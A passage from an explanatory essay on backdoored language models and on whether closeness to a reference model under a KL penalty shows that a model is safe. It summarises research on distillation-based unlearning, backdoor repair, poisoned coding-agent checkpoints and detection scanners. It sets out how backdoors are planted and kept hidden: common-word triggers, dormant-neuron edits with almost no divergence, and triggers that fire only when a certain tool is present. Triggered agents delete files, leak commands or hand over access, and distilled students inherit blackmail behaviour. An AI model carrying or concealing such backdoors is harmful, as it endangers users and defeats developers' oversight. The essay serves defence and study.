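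They then trained the bilingual model to match the clean model's output probabilities on both languages, until the KL divergence was almost zero. For comparison, they trained a randomly initialized model to match the same outputs. Both students behaved like a model that had never learned Korean. But when fine-tuned on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the randomly initialized one took about as long as the clean model. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division.

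In practice, developers rarely have a model that never learned the unwanted skill. In its place, Lee and colleagues used the original model after ordinary *unlearning*, which is training designed to suppress a skill. They tried three unlearning methods and distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialised network. The distilled models resisted relearning much better than the suppressed ones. Each new network learned to behave like the suppressed model without inheriting the weights that still contained the skill.

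Training a network from random weights takes a lot of compute, so the team also tested a compromise. They damaged a copy of the suppressed model by shrinking its weights toward zero and adding random noise, then repaired it by distilling the undamaged suppressed model into it. More damage made the skill harder to relearn but also made the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute. The method required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. *Removing Backdoor Behaviors with Unlabeled Data*, from 2023, had already combined partial re-initialization with distillation to remove backdoors from other neural networks without labelled data.

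The loss of general ability was more visible in a larger, pretrained model. Lee and colleagues applied their method to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. The knowledge became harder to relearn, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88 points on average. They attribute the drop to too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

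These experiments tested skills rather than backdoors, but the reasoning should also apply to a backdoor that developers have already suppressed. But a teacher whose backdoor still works can pass it on if the training data elicits the behaviour, as in the earlier distillation experiments. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found that most earlier language-model backdoors do not pass to students, then designed one that does. Its trigger combines several words that often appear separately in ordinary distillation data. Each word alone changes the teacher's predictions slightly, which is enough for the student to learn the backdoor, while the teacher still looks normal in tests.

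*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar result for image models. The attack finds patterns that many clean images already contain and mislabels images that contain them, rather than adding an artificial mark. Distillation on clean data removed most artificial triggers but preserved these natural ones. A developer who distils an untrusted model without first suppressing its backdoor therefore relies on the attacker having chosen a trigger that is rare in clean data.

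### Keeping the poisoned anchor on selected prompts

A poisoned model can be a good reference on prompts where it behaves well. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, June 2026) uses this to repair models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests. The method starts from the poisoned model and a single reported failure (a prompt and the unsafe reply to it).

The first stage looks for the trigger. For each prompt token, the software calculates how much a small change in the token's internal representation would affect the probability of the unsafe reply. It then splits the tokens into high- and low-sensitivity groups and treats the high-sensitivity group as the trigger. In tests on a Llama model, this stage found about 88% or more of the true trigger tokens, and between 9% and 19% of the tokens it selected were harmless.

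The second stage fine-tunes the poisoned model on 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts. It minimizes the sum of three losses:

refusal loss + KL on harmful prompts without the trigger + KL on harmless prompts

The refusal loss trains the model to refuse each harmful prompt, with and without the suspected trigger. Both KL terms use the poisoned model as the anchor, and they measure KL(poisoned model ‖ repaired model), the reverse of the usual order. Neither term applies to prompts with the trigger. On the prompts they cover, the poisoned model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, which is the behaviour the developers want to keep.

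The choice of prompts for the KL term strongly affects whether the backdoor survives. Suppose a KL term of the same strength also covered harmful prompts with the trigger, where the poisoned model complies 99% of the time. If compliance and refusal are each a single reply, the refusal loss and the KL term would balance at a compliance rate of 49.5%. Doubling the KL term would raise the compliance rate to 66%.

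Gao and colleagues tested five backdoor attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured accuracy on a film-review task. They also removed or changed parts of the method. Each range in the table covers the five attacks.

| Training | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | 95–99% | 94–95% |
| KL terms only | 92–98% | 92–93% |
| Refusal and KL, but no prompts with the trigger | 88–96% | 92–93% |
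| Refusal only | 1–5% | 49% |
| Refusal with an L2 (squared-difference) penalty instead of KL | 0–2% | 49% |
| Refusal with both KL terms doubled | 1–3% | 82–93% |
| Full method | 0–1% | 92–94% |

The KL terms alone barely changed the backdoor, because training started from the reference and the model already matched it. Training without triggered prompts also did little, since the model already refused harmful requests without the trigger. Refusal training on triggered prompts removed the backdoor but reduced accuracy to 49%, about chance for a two-choice task. Adding the KL terms prevented this loss of accuracy.

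The table also comes closest to the missing test of anchor strength with a poisoned reference. ASR was 1–5% without the KL terms, 0–1% at normal strength and 1–3% at double strength, so a stronger pull toward the poisoned model did not clearly preserve more of its backdoor. But the supervised training directly targeted a known trigger and applied no KL term to triggered prompts. The results don't show what happens when the penalty covers those prompts or when no training targets the behaviour.

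The repair reduced ability slightly more on harder tasks. On school mathematics, the poisoned models' accuracy was 56–61% before the repair and 53–60% after it, while the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 91–98% to 0–5%. The repair used low-rank fine-tuning, so removing the added weights would restore the backdoor.

A second backdoor may survive if the reported failure doesn't reveal its trigger. Gao and colleagues considered a model that responds to either of two triggers, and warned that one round of repair may find only the stronger one. They removed the other in a second round, using a reported prompt that contained both triggers. If the second trigger had never appeared in a report, the method would have had no prompts containing it to train on.

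*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the poisoned model both to preserve good behaviour and to supply the correction. The paper studies language models that fill in many masked words at once instead of writing from left to right. A frozen copy of the poisoned model receives a prompt without the trigger, while the model in training receives the same prompt with the trigger inserted. One KL term trains the model to match the frozen copy's predictions. Another keeps the two models' predictions the same when neither prompt contains the trigger.

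This method does not need a fixed refusal as its target, so it also works on backdoors that insert malicious code or promote a brand. With 512 unlabelled prompts, it lowered the average ASR from 95% to 1%. Average quality, which another AI model rated from 1 to 5, fell only from 3.57 to 3.56, though one model with a content-insertion backdoor fell from 3.76 to 3.38. For the marmalade assistant, the method would delete "marmalade" from a request and train the model to reply as it would have to the shorter version. This would remove the penguin fact but might also produce a recipe without marmalade, so the method suits triggers that don't change what the user is asking for.

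Wang and colleagues find the trigger by masking each word in turn. They look for a word that strongly changes the predicted reply but that the rest of the prompt does not make more likely. Their detector caught 99.3% of triggered inputs while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones.

When a disposition has no trigger, there may be no word to delete and no set of prompts on which the old model is a safe anchor. For example, if an assistant tends to recommend one brand of pan when answering ordinary questions about frying, a KL term on those questions would favour keeping that habit.

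## What closeness to an anchor of unknown origin establishes

Developers who use a KL penalty can report how far the policy has moved from its reference model. A small divergence limits how often the policy can do something that the reference rarely does, but it doesn't show on its own that the policy is safe. The limit depends on how rare the behaviour is in the reference, which developers may not know if somebody else made that model.

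### A ceiling on new bad behaviour

Let p be the share of replies in which the reference does some bad thing, and q the policy's share, over the same mix of prompts. The inequality behind the earlier floor on surviving behaviour applies here too:

KL ≥ q × ln(q/p) + (1−q) × ln((1−q)/(1−p))

To get a ceiling from it, split each logarithm in two. The right-hand side becomes

q × ln(1/p) + (1−q) × ln(1/(1−p)) − [ q × ln(1/q) + (1−q) × ln(1/(1−q)) ]

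The middle term is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. The bracket is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q, which is at most ln 2, or 0.69, the value for a fair coin. Therefore KL ≥ q × ln(1/p) − ln 2, and rearranging gives

q ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

The table shows the highest rate of bad behaviour that this formula allows the policy.

| Reference's rate (p) | Ceiling at 0.5 nats | Ceiling at 5 nats | Ceiling at 50 nats |
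|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 82% | none |
| 1 in a million | 9% | 41% | none |
| 1 in a billion | 6% | 27% | none |
| 1 in a trillion | 4% | 21% | none |

The last column is realistic for replies of a few hundred tokens.

The ceiling falls slowly as p shrinks because it depends on the logarithm of p. The formula also overstates the ceiling. For a rate of one in a million and 0.5 nats, it gives 9%, while solving the original inequality gives 5%. Even with the exact solution, a 1% ceiling at 0.5 nats would require a reference that misbehaves less than about once in 10²⁴ replies.

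No test can show that the rate is that low. If a million test replies contain nothing bad, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate on similar prompts is below about three in a million. At a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, the formula then allows the policy a rate of up to 9.4%. Ten million clean replies would lower that limit only to 7.9%.

These are worst cases, in which all of the policy's divergence from the reference goes into one bad behaviour. Training rarely produces this, so a policy close to a well-behaved reference will usually misbehave much less than the ceiling allows, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

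### One triggered prompt in a million

Suppose that one prompt in a million mentions marmalade, and that the reference adds a penguin fact to 99% of its replies to those prompts and to almost none of the others. Across all prompts, the reference's probability p of adding a penguin fact is about 0.00000099, so ln(1/p) is 13.8. With an average divergence of 0.5 nats, the ceiling is 1.19/13.8, or about 9%.

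On the marmalade prompts alone, p is 0.99 and ln(1/p) is 0.01. Even if the divergence on those prompts were also 0.5 nats, the formula would give a ceiling of about 119, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A small divergence on these prompts would be bad news, since at 0.5 nats at least 78% of the replies must still contain a penguin fact.

The 9% ceiling limits how far penguin facts could spread into replies about other things. It does not really constrain the backdoor, because marmalade replies make up one in a million of the total whatever the policy does with them.

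The backdoor makes little difference on ordinary requests, because only about one in a million would set it off. But an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every request, which raises the misbehaviour rate to close to 99%. The reported divergence doesn't change, because the developer measured it on a different mix of prompts. The attacker doesn't have to be the user, either. An agent reads files and web pages as it works, so anyone who can get the trigger into one of them can set off the backdoor.

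### Where anchors come from

Many developers start from a model that someone else trained, and the reference for their own tuning is then a copy of it. *Lazare, veni foras*, a November 2026 Microsoft study by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, points out that the downloaded file is often a modified version of the original release, such as a compressed or fine-tuned copy or a merger of several models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people also commonly share adapters, the small sets of added weights produced by low-rank training. An attacker can publish a backdoored adapter and wait for others to merge it into their models.

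Some popular copies differ from the original on purpose. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) notes that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names. The word means that someone has altered the model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests. Individuals upload most of these models, and some have been downloaded millions of times. A backdoor added in the same edit would be hard to tell apart from the advertised change.

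Distilled models can inherit problems from their teachers without anyone intending it. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) describes earlier work by Conmy in which student models picked up negative emotion, blackmail by agents and political censorship. Removing training documents that obviously showed the trait did not always prevent this. A developer who knows who distilled a model may therefore still not know which traits it inherited.

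### A poisoned checkpoint that looks like an improvement

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built backdoored checkpoints of the kind an attacker might publish, using Qwen models of 4 and 9 billion parameters that act as coding agents. The trigger was a keyword in the name or contents of a file. When the agent read the keyword, it issued a command that deleted the user's files, leaked every later command or gave the attacker access to the computer, depending on the version.

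They planted the backdoor with SFT, which made the models worse at ordinary coding, and then used a short run of GRPO to recover the lost ability. For the version that leaks commands, the table gives average scores on two coding benchmarks and the attack success rate (ASR) on projects not in the training data.

| Model size and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
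| 4 billion, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| 4 billion, after SFT | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| 4 billion, after 12 GRPO steps | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9 billion, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| 9 billion, after SFT | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| 9 billion, after 22 GRPO steps | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

The smaller poisoned model scored higher than the original on one benchmark, which would give people a reason to download it. The larger one's average scores did not recover, mostly because it ran out of time on more tasks.

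Syros and colleagues set β to zero in the GRPO stage. They expected a KL penalty to pull the policy back toward the degraded coding of the model after SFT, which would have been the reference. The backdoor survived without a penalty, as in the earlier experiments where inertia was enough to preserve it. But the stage lasted only 12 to 22 steps, so this is weak evidence that the backdoor would survive a long training run by a developer who downloads the model later.

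### An edited copy with almost no divergence

Zeng and colleagues planted a backdoor without ordinary training. Their method, Lazarus, finds dormant neurons, which stay close to zero on almost every input, in the model's last feed-forward block. It rewrites a few of them to respond to a trigger, and each one forces one token of the attacker's command. Each forced token is added to the model's input and activates the next neuron, until the command is complete. A seven-token command needs about seven neurons, and seven tokens are enough to download and run a script of any length.

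The researchers compared each edited model with its clean original on inputs without the trigger, using KL(original ‖ edited) for the next token.

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used | ASR | Divergence on ordinary input (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal, 8 billion | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal, 8 billion | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
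| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

None of the edited models produced the command on the ordinary inputs tested. The target in Sabbaghi and colleagues' safety training, about 0.1 nats per token, was 6 to 45 times as large as the divergences here.

These are the best measurements of how little a small average divergence can establish. The comparison was with a clean model, so even closeness to a trusted model on ordinary prompts does not rule out a backdoor. For Nemotron, the version with the higher attack success rate was also closer to the original.

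A Lazarus backdoor also seems likely to survive later tuning. The edited neurons stay near zero on ordinary prompts, so gradients from those prompts, whether from the reward or a KL penalty, should barely change them. This is an inference from the design, and an experiment on tuned copies would give better evidence.

Earlier editing methods may be less of a threat. Li and colleagues tested several attacks under the same conditions and found that weight edits that had worked on older models were much less effective on recent open ones. Lazarus worked on all three recent models that Zeng and colleagues tried, so Li and colleagues' result probably reflects the particular methods they tested.

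Also in November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned in a blog post, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. So far the evidence comes from laboratories. Syros and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes and did not release the poisoned models. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). None of these accounts documents an attack on real users through a backdoored language model. That is only mildly reassuring, because a victim would see a harmful command but might never trace it to the weights.

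### What records of origin can show

A publisher can sign a model file cryptographically. Anyone who trusts the publisher's key can then check that its holder signed the file and that nobody has changed the file since. A fuller record of origin might name the base model, the training data and each later modification.

These checks would expose a Lazarus edit made after signing, but not one made before signing by an employee with access to the weights, which Zeng and colleagues regard as the main risk for companies that train their own models. Syros and colleagues' checkpoint was poisoned during training, so a signature on it would still be valid, but would prove only who published the model. Training records help only if they are complete and accurate, and an attacker has no reason to record the poisoned examples.

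Scanning a model file for malware does not rule out a learned backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in the file, which can run as soon as someone loads it, from a conditional behaviour that the model has learned. Ordinary security tools look for the code, but a learned behaviour is stored as numbers in the weights, like everything else the model has learned.

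Knowing a model's provenance is more useful when there is a trusted original to compare it with. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly while Lazarus makes large changes to a few. Kerkoporta would be harder to catch this way because it is itself a fine-tuning run, so its changes should look like those of any other. If the poison entered during pretraining, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the base model already contains it and the comparison won't reveal it.

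### Looking for a backdoor in the model

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner designed to recover backdoor triggers without a clean original model. The scanner relies on two observations. Poisoned models tend to memorize the examples that poisoned them, so a tester can get a model to reproduce some of that text. Triggers also produce distinctive patterns in a model's output probabilities and attention heads. The scanner extracts memorized text, looks for strings that recur in it, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these patterns.

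The detection method worked well on backdoors with fixed outputs, such as one repeated phrase. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 20%. For backdoors that insert insecure code, where the output varies, the method recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

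The scanner concentrates on fixed triggers, and its developers expect triggers that depend on context to be harder to reconstruct, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. Syros and colleagues built an agent with such a trigger, which obeyed the keyword only when the surrounding software offered it a particular tool. With the tool present, the attack success rate was 62.8% for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger, and it fell to zero for both without the tool. A tester who tried the exact keyword in software without that tool would therefore have missed the backdoor.

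Triggers defined by a meaning instead of a specific string are also hard to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known bad action to conditions such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An easier goal is to find phrases related to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that ranked phrases about being deployed highest for a model whose trigger word was "DEPLOYMENT". None of those phrases set off the backdoor, but they would have shown a human investigator where to look next.

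Researchers disagree somewhat about how much an auditor has to know in advance. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. Ordinary models have many harmless conditional behaviours, such as replying in Spanish when a prompt asks for it, and a search for anything conditional would find all of them. This claim is not proven, and the scanner's 36 detections are evidence against it, since the scanner doesn't assume a known target behaviour. Their argument is more convincing for backdoors that leave no memorized text.

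Hughes and colleagues found triggers hard to recover, even knowing the attacker's aim. Two methods that optimize a prompt to produce the bad behaviour never found the planted string, but found others that worked just as well. A third method, which measures how sharply each token interferes with the weights responsible for refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Noticing that something was wrong with the models was easier, because many had become vulnerable to other strings too. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to crude planting, so a careful attacker would probably leave fewer such signs.

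A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations while the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that predicted when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, ranking a triggered case above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Such probes can work as an alarm during use, but they can't rule out a backdoor in a reference model beforehand, because nothing shows in the activations until the trigger appears.

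Harabor and colleagues tested whether the same signal could switch backdoors off. They steered 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters by adding a fixed direction to their activations. A direction built from the questions in Anthropic's work on probes did no better than a random one. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user wouldn't have the trigger. Probes may still detect backdoors, since a direction that reveals a behaviour need not control it.

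Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build a detector that finds Lazarus edits without needing a clean original. It flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints and 9.7% of the clean ones. Suppose a hub holds 10,000 checkpoints and an attacker has edited 100 of them. The detector would flag about 91 edited checkpoints and 960 clean ones, so only about 9% of the flagged checkpoints would actually be edited. Passing the test is more informative, because only about 9 of the 8,950 checkpoints that passed would be edited, which lowers the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. Both figures assume that the attacker uses this kind of edit and doesn't adapt to the detector.

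Most published detection rates apply only under that assumption. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of a model's life rarely worked against attacks made at another stage. Theoretical results also show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some kinds of model can carry backdoors that no efficient test can find.

### Two positions on trusting an anchor

One view is that a KL bound should not count as a safety argument until the developer has separate evidence about the anchor. The argument holds only if the policy is close to the reference, the reference almost never misbehaves, and the prompts used to measure both resemble those the model will meet in use. Training logs support only the first condition. Testing can support the second, but weakly, since the ceiling is still 9.4% after a million clean replies. The third fails if an attacker can choose some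 of the prompts.

People who hold this view can also point out that the KL penalty tends to preserve a bad behaviour that doesn't affect the reward. Closeness to the reference model would then be a weak reason for confidence, because the penalty that keeps the model close also helps preserve the bad behaviour.

The opposing view is that a possible hidden flaw in the anchor is a poor reason to give up the penalty's protection against a common failure. When there is no penalty, developers regularly see policies exploit the mistakes of a reward model, whereas attacks through poisoned anchors are so far known mainly from experiments. A model that millions of people have used for months has at least behaved tolerably on the prompts they send, and a policy near it will probably do the same.

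Dropping the KL penalty alone would do little to remove a backdoor, since several backdoors have survived training without the penalty. Most developers who worry about an unknown trigger can't supply training that discourages the behaviour it sets off.

Wide use of a model is fairly good evidence against a broad disposition, such as recommending one brand of pan, because that would show up on ordinary prompts. It is very weak evidence against a backdoor whose trigger almost nobody types. This evidence also applies only to the exact file people used. An edited copy of a well-tested model hasn't had the same testing, even if its benchmark scores match. Zeng and colleagues warn users not to treat popularity as evidence of safety.

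The case for anchoring is also much stronger when an imperfect reward model scores open-ended conversation than when a program can check the answers.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. A developer can keep the KL penalty because it prevents bad text, and still leave the divergence out of the argument that the model is safe to deploy. I expect most of the remaining disagreement to be about agents, where a single triggered reply can run a command.

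Microsoft's advice, as Pogorelec reports it, is to give an agent only the permissions it needs, run its code in an isolated environment, restrict its network access and require a person to approve high-impact commands. These limits reduce the damage from either a hidden trigger or an exploited reward, so the advice applies even when it is unclear which is responsible.
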